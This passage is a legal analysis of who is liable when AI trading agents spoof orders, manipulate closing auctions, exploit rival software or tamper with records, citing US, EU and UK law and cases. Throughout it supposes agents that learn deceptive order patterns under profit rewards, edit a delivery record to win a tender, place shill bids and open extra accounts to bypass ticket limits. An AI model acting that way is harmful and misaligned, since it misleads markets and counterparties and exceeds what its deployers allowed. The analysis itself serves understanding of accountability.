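A company can't intend anything itself, so American federal law treats its employees' intent as the company's. The rule that made Hilton liable for its purchasing agent applies to federal crimes generally and goes back to a 1909 Supreme Court decision, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. If the wholesaler's finance director had placed the orange juice orders planning to cancel them, both the director and the wholesaler would have been guilty.

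When an AI agent places the orders, no employee has an intent to cancel them that the law could attribute to the wholesaler. Treating the agent as a tool makes the orders the wholesaler's own, but it doesn't supply that intent, because a tool has no state of mind.

Prosecutors have sometimes proved what a company knew by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The appeals court let the jury add one employee's knowledge of the withdrawals to another's knowledge of the reporting rule. Courts have been much less willing to find an intent to deceive by combining employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a civil fraud case from 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to find a guilty state of mind by adding up what innocent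 employees knew. Combining knowledge would rarely help in a case about a spoofing agent, because the employees may not have known any part of the plan.

English law is no easier for prosecutors. Since the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company can be guilty of an economic crime that one of its senior managers commits, but a senior manager must still have committed it.

A bolder approach is to look for the intent in the agent itself. Byrd's agent scores each action by its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. A decoy bid costs a small fee and earns nothing by itself, so it can score well only because of the more profitable sale that follows. That is close to what people mean by placing an order for a purpose. A language model might go further and write down a plan to cancel. But the spoofing ban applies to a "person", and American courts are supposed to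 resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. I doubt a judge would send the case to a jury on this theory unless Congress first changed the statute.

### Is recklessness or willful blindness enough?

A prosecutor can't prove spoofing by showing that it was reckless to let a profit-seeking agent trade without testing it. According to Byrd, reckless trading "will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation" under CFTC guidance, and Byrd infers that inadvertent spoofing by an agent may be lawful too.

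The argument has a better chance under the CFTC's broader rule against manipulative schemes and in civil cases under section 10(b). In securities cases, recklessness usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger the defendant knew about or that was too obvious to miss. A trading firm that had read Byrd's paper, trained its own agent on profit alone, let it cancel orders freely and never tested it would have reason to worry about liability. A wholesaler that bought a general-purpose agent to hedge its juice costs could argue that there was little published evidence that such agents spoof.

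Willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth, is harder to prove in federal court than under the Model Penal Code. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that a defendant must strongly suspect a fact and also take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A finance director who suspects the agent of spoofing and switches off its order log is probably willfully blind, but a director who has never thought about the matter is not, however careless that is.

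Even then, willful blindness proves only knowledge, and the spoofing ban requires intent. The difference matters less in practice, because a person who is almost certain that the agent will cancel its large orders, and lets it send them anyway, would have trouble convincing a jury that he or she didn't intend the cancellations.

### What a pattern of orders proves

Authorities often have no confession or incriminating email. *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) explains that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority may then try to infer manipulative intent from the orders and trades themselves. Statistics served the same purpose in Coscia's case, where only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

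The inference works for a human trader, or a program that follows a human's rules, because it's hard to think of an innocent way to produce that record. But training can lead an agent to produce it without anyone intending to spoof. A company's lawyers could repeat the agent's training in front of an expert, with the same reward and no mention of spoofing, and show that the pattern still appears. Before his trial, regulators asked Coscia why his program canceled large orders that were about to fill, and he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." A company could truthfully give much the same answer about a learning agent.

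Prosecutors would need to look at the choices people made around the training. Suppose a firm trained ten versions of an agent, saw that the most profitable one made its money by placing large orders that it always canceled, and used that version to trade. Although nobody wrote the strategy, the firm chose it knowing how it worked, which is not very different from asking a programmer to write it. If the firm looked only at the profits, its choice would be much weaker evidence of intent.

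### Keeping the agent after a warning

Prosecutors have their best case when a company is warned about its agent's trading and lets it continue. Suppose the exchange writes to the wholesaler on March 3, listing 40 times the wholesaler's agent canceled large sell orders moments after a small purchase went through. The finance director reads the letter and leaves the agent running, and on March 4 the agent does the same thing again.

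The intent to cancel has to exist when the order goes in, and by March 4 a person who controls the agent knows what it does with its large orders. The director doesn't approve each order, but Coscia didn't personally place his 450,000 large orders either. He decided to run software that he knew would cancel them. Federal criminal law also treats people who willfully cause an act as if they had done it themselves, so having software place the orders wouldn't help the director. In the cryptocurrency case *Quoine*, the Singapore judges likewise considered what a program's operator learned between the programming and the trades.

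High-frequency traders cancel nearly all their orders, so the director learns very little from a warning only that the agent cancels a lot of them. A description of the pattern, with dates, is much harder to explain away. If the wholesaler responds by changing the agent's instructions, testing it and resuming trading, and the agent then finds a new version of the trick, that looks like a failed repair rather than an intention to spoof. Taking away the agent's power to place large orders would be safer.

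The warning also has to reach somebody who can stop the agent. A junior employee who files the letter without understanding it hasn't decided to do anything. A letter on March 3 also doesn't make the February orders criminal, because criminal law generally requires the intent to exist at the time of the act.

A company that never examines its agent's orders may therefore be safer from a spoofing charge than one that checks them but reacts slowly. This is one reason regulators also rely on duties to supervise and on rules that don't require proof of intent.

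## Can regulators punish the deployer without proving intent?

Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom can punish the deployer without proving intent, because their main rule against manipulation depends on whether an order misleads the market. American regulators can punish a broker or a registered futures firm for weak controls. An ordinary business such as the drinks wholesaler has few duties to maintain such controls, so American regulators would probably have to prove at least recklessness to punish it over its futures trades.

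### Misleading orders in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits market manipulation, which Article 12 defines to include placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about a financial instrument's supply, demand or price. The definition also covers orders that hold the price at an abnormal level. Neither part mentions intent. But in cases about spreading false information, the regulator must show that the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false.

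Suppose the wholesaler's agent used its orange juice trick on wheat futures at the Euronext exchange in Paris. It offers 400 contracts, the price dips, and it buys 10 and cancels the offer. The French regulator would have to show that the offer made the supply look larger than it was, but not that anybody planned the cancellation. The wholesaler would have a defense if it had a legitimate reason for the orders and they followed an accepted market practice. This defense is unlikely to help, because national regulators have recognized very few such practices, mostly arrangements that support trading in rarely traded shares.

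Intent can still matter indirectly. Honest traders often cancel orders, and an order is misleading only if it misrepresents what the trader is willing to do. The European Commission's list of manipulative practices describes spoofing as using orders "with no intention to be executed", and a company could argue that its software has no intentions. The regulator's best reply is to point to the agent's behavior. If the agent withdraws the large order whenever somebody is about to fill it, nobody could ever have bought the 400 contracts, and other traders were misled just as badly as if a human had planned it.

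The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover, and regulators can also take the profits from the breach. They must consider how responsible the company was, so a lack of intent may reduce the fine. In *Grande Stevens v Italy* (2014), which concerned fines for misleading the market about Fiat, the European Court of Human Rights treated the fines as criminal. A company could cite that ruling to argue that a very large fine requires some fault.

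A prison sentence does require intent. A separate EU directive from 2014 requires member states, except Denmark, to make market manipulation a crime at least in serious cases and when it is intentional. It also makes a company liable if poor supervision by its managers allowed a person under its authority to commit the offense. An AI agent is not a person, so that rule doesn't apply to a company whose agent acted alone.

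### Duties to control trading software

Regulators can punish a firm for failing to control its trading agent without proving that the agent's trading was manipulation. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms and exchanges, a firm that trades by algorithm must have effective controls to ensure that its systems can't be used in a way that breaks the Market Abuse Regulation or an exchange's rules. It must also test and monitor those systems, set trading limits and tell its regulator that it uses algorithmic trading. Detailed rules require a kill function, which can cancel all the firm's unfilled orders at once, and automatic surveillance for signs of manipulation.

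Algorithmic trading here means that a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. A language model that trades without human approval fits this definition, just as older programs do.

Regulators enforced these duties against Citigroup after a trader's mistake in London, without having to show that anyone wanted prices to fall. On May 2, 2022, the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the rest. In 2024, two British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in total for its weak controls, and Germany's regulator fined another Citigroup company almost €13 million.

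Article 17 applies to investment firms and to some other companies that trade directly as members of an exchange, so it does not cover a wholesaler that sends its orders through a broker.

### UK law and the Mills Review

The UK kept the Market Abuse Regulation when it left the EU, so Articles 12 and 15 work in much the same way there. In *Winterflood Securities v Financial Services Authority* (2010), decided under an earlier statute, the Court of Appeal held that a market maker could commit market abuse without meaning to mislead the market, and the firm had to pay a £4 million fine. However, the criminal offense of creating a misleading impression of the market, under the Financial Services Act 2012, requires intent to create that impression.

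The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can also act against individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each important part of a financial firm has a named manager who is responsible for it. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the FCA can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This is close to a negligence rule, and it gives the manager little room to blame an AI agent.

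*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) considers how well the Senior Managers Regime will cope with AI agents. The FCA had asked Sheldon Mills, one of its own senior officials, to study AI in retail financial services. The review sets out five roles for the human, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches while the AI acts within agreed limits. The senior manager remains accountable in all five, and the review finds the regime effective for the first three. Oversight gets harder in the fourth, where the human only approves actions that the AI has prepared. In the fifth, where the human only observes, a firm may struggle to produce evidence that anyone had meaningful control.

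Firms told Mills that they wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Without it, cautious managers may refuse to use agents, while others may assume that checking a dashboard weekly is enough. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify this and monitor how firms move toward more autonomous AI, but concludes that the overall framework is sound. A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

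The review is less useful on market manipulation. Wholesale markets were outside its scope except for their effects on retail customers, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. Mills does suggest that the FCA build AI tools to search orders and trades across markets for signs of abuse, and leave enforcement decisions to humans. Such tools would suit a rule about misleading orders particularly well, since much of the evidence is in the order book.

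### Carelessness under American law

The nearest American equivalent is section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. Its first paragraph covers schemes to defraud and requires scienter. The second covers obtaining money through an untrue or misleading statement, and the third covers any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser". In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that negligence is enough for the second and third paragraphs. It noted that the third concerns the practice's effect on investors, not the defendant's culpability.

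Section 17(a) could apply to a firm that carelessly let an agent manipulate share prices. But it covers only the offer or sale of securities, so it doesn't cover orange juice futures. Its third paragraph protects purchasers, so it is a better fit for an agent that pushes a price up and then sells than for one that pushes a price down and then buys. The second paragraph requires a statement, and whether an order to buy or sell counts as one is debatable. Most courts also don't let private investors sue under section 17(a), so the SEC has to bring the case.

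Brokers face stricter duties under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits, and must watch for illegal trading. The rule covers customers' orders as well as the broker's own. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2013 against Knight Capital, whose faulty software had sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and paid a $12 million penalty.

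In January 2025 Two Sigma, a large investment adviser that manages hedge funds, agreed to pay $90 million for not fixing known weaknesses in the controls over its trading models. An employee had changed some of the models without approval.

Brokers must also supervise their staff under the rules of FINRA, the industry body that polices them. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that once an AI system can take actions, these supervision rules and the record-keeping rules apply to it. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where a human should oversee an agent, how to record its decisions and how to restrict what it can do. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, warns that an agent with a badly designed reward function could harm investors or markets, as happened in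 Byrd's simulated stock market. The post adds that FINRA's existing rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply.

The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC punish a broker that fails to supervise "another person" who breaks the law, but that provision may not apply if the only wrongdoer is software. The CFTC's Regulation 166.3 is better suited to this case because it requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the CFTC doesn't have to prove that anybody committed another violation.

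The wholesaler isn't registered, so the CFTC would have to rely on Rule 180.1, which prohibits anyone from intentionally or recklessly using a manipulative device. The CFTC takes recklessness to mean a departure from ordinary care so great that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. Husch Blackwell's lawyers warn on LexBlog that even recklessness presupposes a person with the required state of mind, and that CFTC staff did not address this problem in their December 2024 advisory on AI.

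The best evidence against the wholesaler might be its accounts. A company that buys juice futures as a hedge should gain on them when the price of juice rises and lose when it falls. If the futures trading makes a small profit nearly every day, whichever way the price moves, the agent is doing something other than hedging. One month of such profits wouldn't prove recklessness, but a finance director who saw a year of them and asked no questions would find it much harder to deny.

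### Athena's last two seconds

The SEC (2014) called its settlement with Athena Capital Research, a New York trading firm, the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trader. Athena had used an algorithm code-named Gravy to influence the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq shares from June to December 2009.

Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at the end of the day. Suppose customers want to buy 10,000 more shares at the close than others want to sell. A firm can offer to sell them those shares at the closing price, and must then buy 10,000 shares to deliver. If it bought them gradually during the afternoon at $20.00 and the stock closed at $20.00, it would make nothing. If it waits until the last two seconds, its own buying might push the price from $20.00 to $20.04. It pays about $20.02 on average and sells the whole lot at the $20.04 close, for a profit of $200. (These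 figures are invented, but the sequence follows the SEC's account.)

Athena's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares in the last seconds of the day. Another set of algorithms, called Collars, gave Athena's auction orders priority, so the firm filled at least part of them more than 98% of the time. Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

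The SEC charged Athena under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, which require scienter. As evidence, it had internal emails in which the firm described what it was doing as "owning the game".

An agent rewarded for profit in closing auctions might find the same strategy without anyone writing such emails. Their absence would matter little in the EU, because Article 12 specifically covers trading at the close that misleads investors who rely on closing prices. In the United States, the SEC could try section 17(a)(3). When the firm sold at $20.04, the purchasers overpaid, and a firm that failed to notice that it dominated trading every day at 4 pm was probably negligent. But on days with too many sellers, the firm would push the price down and buy cheaply. The victims would then be sellers, whom section 17(a)(3) doesn't mention.

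Futures law has a more suitable rule for this one tactic. The section of the Commodity Exchange Act that bans spoofing also bans conduct that shows "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period. A careless owner of an agent like Gravy would therefore be easier to punish than a careless owner of an agent that spoofs.

### People who trade through a broker

If a customer connects an AI agent to a Robinhood account and the agent manipulates a share price, most of the American rules that don't require intent apply to someone other than the customer.

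| Rule | What the regulator must prove | Does it bind someone who trades through a broker? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK Market Abuse Regulation, Articles 12 and 15 | The order was likely to mislead | Yes |
| MiFID II, Article 17 | The firm's controls were not effective | No |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Negligence | Yes, when offering or selling securities |
| SEC market access rule | The broker's controls were not reasonably designed | No |
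| CFTC Regulation 166.3 | The firm did not supervise diligently | No |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Recklessness | Yes, in futures and commodities |

European law is strict even with amateurs. A person in Madrid who asks an agent to make money on Spanish shares, and never learns that it placed deceptive orders, has still broken Article 15 of the Market Abuse Regulation. A regulator would probably be lenient with a first offender, but it can impose a fine.

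The American approach relies on brokers to catch the problem. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for the agent's trades, but they can't exempt the broker that sends those trades to an exchange from the market access rule. That broker sees every order but not the customer's instructions or the agent's reasoning, so it may notice a pattern of large canceled orders without knowing why the agent places them. It can still refuse the orders, which would protect the market better than an investigation several years later.

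The company that supplies the agent might also owe duties if it counts as a broker or an investment adviser. The Securities Exchange Act defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for other people. Courts consider, among other things, whether the company takes a commission on each trade and handles customers' money. A supplier that charges a flat $20 a month and never touches the money has a good argument that it only sells software. The argument is weaker if the supplier takes a share of each trade or builds the connection that sends orders to the market.

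Whether the supplier is an adviser depends on whether it is paid for advice about securities. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't need to register, because its advice was impersonal. An agent that builds a portfolio around one customer's savings and goals looks much less like a newsletter. But the Husch Blackwell lawyers point out that it is unclear whether the adviser would be the developer, the platform that deploys the agent or the company that licenses it to customers.

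Regulators discussed these questions throughout 2026 without settling them. In April, SEC staff issued guidance on when the provider of an interface for trading crypto securities can avoid registering as a broker (PwC, *CFTC's Selig on the Hill*, 2026). An interface that passes on a customer's choice is easier to exempt than an agent that makes the choice. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had questioned the SEC about the safety of agentic trading after Robinhood's launch.

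The CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, told staff to explain how its registration rules apply to developers of software that doesn't hold customers' assets, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In May he said that rules on how exchanges and other regulated companies use AI might follow (Corso, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026).

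At a CFTC forum on October 28, Chair Selig imagined a household appliance that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. He used the example to ask whether the developer must register, who is responsible for what the agent does and how a regulator would identify the customer behind it, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views.

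### Taking the winnings

Even if nobody deserves punishment, it seems wrong for a company to keep money its agent made by misleading the market. Disgorgement requires a defendant to give up the profits of a violation, which can leave a company no better off than before it broke the rules. Regulators often seek disgorgement together with a penalty.

The Supreme Court made disgorgement easier to obtain in *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided unanimously on June 4, 2026. The SEC had accused Ongkaruck Sripetch of penny-stock fraud, and he argued that it could not take his profits without proving that investors had lost money. The Second Circuit in New York had required proof of financial loss, while the First and Ninth Circuits had not. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on traditional principles of equity, under which a court can take unjust profits without proof that a victim lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey,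 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*).

The ruling would help in a case about a trading agent. An agent that spoofs shares may take two dollars from each of thousands of anonymous traders, and proving each loss would cost more than the case is worth. The agent's profits are much easier to calculate from the broker's records.

Disgorgement is a remedy for a violation, so the SEC must first prove one. If the only rule that applies requires scienter and nobody had it, the company keeps the money. The SEC can sometimes recover profits from an innocent person who holds them, but only when somebody else broke the law to get them. Proving negligence under section 17(a)(3) would be enough for disgorgement, but the SEC would then generally have five years to claim the profits, rather than the ten it has for a violation that requires scienter.

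Disgorgement also can't exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and must be awarded for victims, as the Supreme Court held in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). If an agent made $60,000 from deceptive orders and paid $3,000 in trading fees, the SEC could probably recover $57,000. Because regulators don't catch every scheme, they also need a penalty to discourage carelessness.

Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement* notes that the Court left two questions open in *Sripetch*: whether a later statute removed the requirement that the money be for victims, and whether the SEC can take profits when returning them to investors isn't feasible. The second question would arise if thousands of traders had each lost two dollars. In a concurrence, Justice Clarence Thomas also questioned whether defendants facing disgorgement under the current statute have a right to a jury.

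The CFTC can seek disgorgement over the wholesaler's juice futures under the Commodity Exchange Act, but it too must first prove a violation. Unless it can show that somebody at the wholesaler was at least reckless, the wholesaler will probably keep the agent's profits.

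## What if the agent tampers with the venue, the data or the other side's software?

Liability depends mostly on whether the agent gave somebody false information or got into part of a computer system it wasn't allowed to access. Exploiting a rival's badly designed software can be lawful, even when it costs the rival a lot of money. Forging a record or breaking into a system is usually unlawful, but the main American hacking statute requires intent, and again there may be no person who intended the act. This problem arises with the hotel chain's tender, which the wholesaler's agent won by editing the wholesaler's delivery record.

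### Outguessing a trading robot

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately worked out how the American firm Timber Hill's program set prices for thinly traded shares. The program moved its price after every trade, however small. Larsen told a newspaper that he hadn't set out to trick the robot. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," he said, according to Information Age.

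Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot adds 0.10 kroner to its price after each purchase. A trader buys 5,000 shares at 10.00, then makes nine purchases of 100 shares each, at prices from 10.10 to 10.90. The trader has spent 59,450 kroner, and the price is now 11.00. Selling all 5,900 shares back to the robot at that price brings in 64,900 kroner, a profit of 5,450 before costs. The trading agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained learned much the same strategy.

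A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them fines and suspended prison sentences. They won on appeal, and the prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court, which cleared the men in 2012, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. The legal test did not depend on intent. *Robotsaken*, a 2012 presentation by state prosecutor Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, lists the issues as whether the trades were likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and whether they had held the price at an artificial level.

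The Supreme Court found no manipulation. The traders had bought and sold real shares, and the robot had chosen its own prices. According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, two expert witnesses also testified that the traders' conduct was common in the market.

An AI agent that exploits a weakness in a rival's pricing program with trades it is willing to complete therefore has a fairly good precedent in Norway. The EU's current test is worded much like the Norwegian one, but the ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A regulator could also argue that other investors saw the price rise and took it for real demand.

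### The price feed at Mango Markets

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg interfered with the price data that Mango Markets, a crypto platform, relied on. The platform lent automatically against its customers' holdings, which it valued using prices from other exchanges. Eisenberg used two accounts to sell himself a large bet on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, then bought MNGO on the other exchanges until its price rose sharply. This greatly increased the paper value of the winning side of the bet. He borrowed about $110 million against it and withdrew the money.

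In 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to defraud). Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and they hadn't shown enough of a connection to New York. His ruling on those two charges didn't decide whether Eisenberg manipulated the market, and it doesn't prevent another trial somewhere else.

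The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he had not lied. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button he had implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay. But the platform itself measured the collateral's value, and the price really was high at that moment. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and the trial evidence did not convince the judge that borrowing there included a promise to repay. He wrote that the word on the button "could have been 'access collateral'", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

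The government appealed. In a December 2025 filing, prosecutors pointed out that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also compared the lending program to the software that banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could change or pause the program, as they did after Eisenberg's withdrawal. The appeal seems to be undecided.

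A deployer whose agent did the same thing could rely on this ruling only if the venue required no promises from its users. One paragraph of terms requiring borrowers to repay and not to manipulate the price feed might have changed the result.

### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

In 2023, brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took $25 million from trading bots that were exploiting other people with a tactic called a sandwich attack. In this attack, a bot sees that somebody is about to buy a token and buys it first, which raises the price. That buyer then pays the higher price, and the bot sells at a profit.

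The brothers ran validators, computers that add blocks of transactions to the Ethereum blockchain, and used a few trades as bait. Bots placed orders to buy ahead of those trades. An intermediary called a relay normally keeps a block's contents secret until a validator commits to it, but a flaw in the relay's software let the brothers see the contents early and rearrange them. The bots bought tokens that they could then resell only for far less than they had paid.

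At the trial in 2025, prosecutors called this a "bait and switch" by people posing as legitimate validators. The defense compared it to stealing a base in baseball, according to Unchained's *Mistrial Declared After MEV Brothers Accused of $25 Million Exploit*. After three weeks of evidence, the jury could not agree on a verdict.

On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud and two conspiracy charges. Wire fraud requires deception, and she found that they hadn't lied in carrying out their plan. She did not consider whether they had behaved ethically or committed a crime that prosecutors hadn't charged, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

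The brothers had sent the relay some false data. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that they were acquitted because this data had no effect on what the relay did. In the Renault case, by contrast, the false discount code made the machine treat an order differently. If an AI agent sends a venue false information, the venue's software may therefore matter as much as the agent's logs, because an expert can test whether the venue would have acted the same way without the false information.

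The acquittal is final because the government can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury fails to reach a verdict. Eisenberg is in a weaker position because a jury convicted him, and an appeals court could restore its wire fraud verdict.

### Is whatever the code permits allowed?

Some crypto traders argue that "code is law", meaning anything a program lets a user do is allowed. This argument has some merit when everyone chose to deal through software and nobody wrote any other rules. The participants could inspect the program, or at least decline to use it, and a court that adds rules afterwards punishes people who had no warning. The majority in *Quoine* was similarly reluctant to second-guess trades that both sides had left to software.

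But none of the three cases established that rule. The Norwegian judges applied an ordinary market manipulation statute, and the two American judges asked whether anybody had lied. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the design of Mango Markets didn't determine whether Eisenberg had manipulated MNGO on other exchanges. People who bought the token there at an inflated price hadn't agreed to Mango's code.

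The argument that the code permitted the act would also excuse too much. Every successful intrusion uses something the software allowed, so under this argument exploiting a bug could never be a computer crime.

Jurors don't seem persuaded by the argument either. In October 2026 a Manhattan jury took only about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant over more than $53 million taken from the crypto exchange Uranium Finance (Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*).

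It seems better to treat the code as evidence of what the participants agreed to. It can be strong evidence when there are no written terms, but it is much weaker when a user guide contradicts it and nearly worthless against people who never used the program. An AI agent told to maximize profit may test a venue's software far more thoroughly than a human would and find bugs. Its deployer shouldn't assume it can keep any money the agent makes from them.

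### Fake bidders and ticket limits

Many venues have written rules, and in a few markets the law enforces them without requiring proof of intent. Auctions are the oldest example. Suppose the wholesaler tells its agent to auction surplus whisky for the best price. The highest honest bid is $900 when the agent opens a second account and bids $1,200. A bar then wins the whisky for $1,250.

Under section 2-328 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a buyer can cancel the sale if the seller secretly bid on its own goods, or keep the goods and pay the last good-faith bid. For the bar, that bid is probably $900. The rule applies if the seller "makes or procures" the bid, regardless of what the seller knew or intended. If a court treats the agent as the wholesaler's tool, the bar doesn't have to prove that anybody at the wholesaler knew about the second account.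 Similarly, in English law, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 lets the buyer treat such a sale as fraudulent.

A criminal case would be harder. Federal prosecutors have charged people with wire fraud for bidding up their own items on eBay, but those people had planned the bidding.

The federal Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits bypassing a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits. It also prohibits reselling tickets obtained that way if the reseller took part in the bypass, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

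Violating the Act doesn't require a bot. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in just over a year. The broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert that had a limit of six. A month later the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging among other things that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. The first cases under the Act, against three New York brokers in 2021, ended in settlements.

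If the wholesaler asked an agent to get 20 concert tickets for its best customers, the agent might open four accounts to get past a limit of six. The ban on getting around the controls doesn't require intent, so the wholesaler would probably have broken the Act. To collect civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 for each violation, the FTC must also show that the wholesaler knew the conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. A clear notice on the checkout page would help the FTC, although the wholesaler would dispute that if only its agent had seen the notice. Only the FTC and the states can enforce the Act, so a fan who missed out can't sue under it.

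### A shopping agent that Amazon had barred

Amazon had no special statute to protect its store, so it sued Perplexity under the hacking laws. The trial judge found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, a company kept sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook ordered it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable even though the users had consented.

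In August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction against Perplexity on the question of access, without deciding whether Amazon's refusal of permission mattered. The decision depended partly on how the software works. The browser runs on the customer's computer, and only the browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of what the customer would see, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions. Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that Perplexity itself had therefore not entered Amazon's computers.

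The judges also resolved doubts about the statute in Perplexity's favor, as courts do with criminal statutes. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the ruling stood.

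The Ninth Circuit's decision was the first by a federal appeals court to apply the hacking statute to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court did not decide what would happen if a developer controlled an agent in a way that amounted to the developer entering the site, which might be the case if the agent ran on the developer's own computers.

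The decision is better for developers than for deployers. If the user accesses the website, a company that sends an agent there can't say that the access was the developer's. A shopper who ignores a website's terms of use has little to fear, because the Ninth Circuit has held that breaking them is not by itself hacking. But suppose a brewer tells a wholesaler in writing that it may no longer use the ordering site, and blocks its account. If the wholesaler then opens another account and sends the agent back, the case looks much like *Power Ventures*.

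### Whose intent counts when the agent breaks in?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains several offenses. These are the ones most likely to matter when an agent interferes with a competition.

| Provision | What it covers | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Getting information through access without authorization, or beyond it | Intentional access |
| Section 1030(a)(4) | Using such access to further a fraud and obtain something of value | Knowing access, with intent to defraud |
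| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code, information or a command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C) | Causing damage through access without authorization | Intentional access; recklessness about the damage under (B), nothing more under (C) |

"Damage" includes making data less reliable, so changing a figure in a file can count. A victim can sue as well as report the crime, but usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The trial judge thought Amazon met that threshold by counting the hours its employees spent detecting and blocking Comet.

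Authorization depends partly on the computer's own barriers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant used a valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the database was open to him, even though his reason for using it was forbidden. The Court compared the question to whether a gate is up or down, but did not decide whether a written rule can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

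Every provision in the table applies only if someone acted intentionally or knowingly. If a manager asked the agent only for a good price, there may be no such person.

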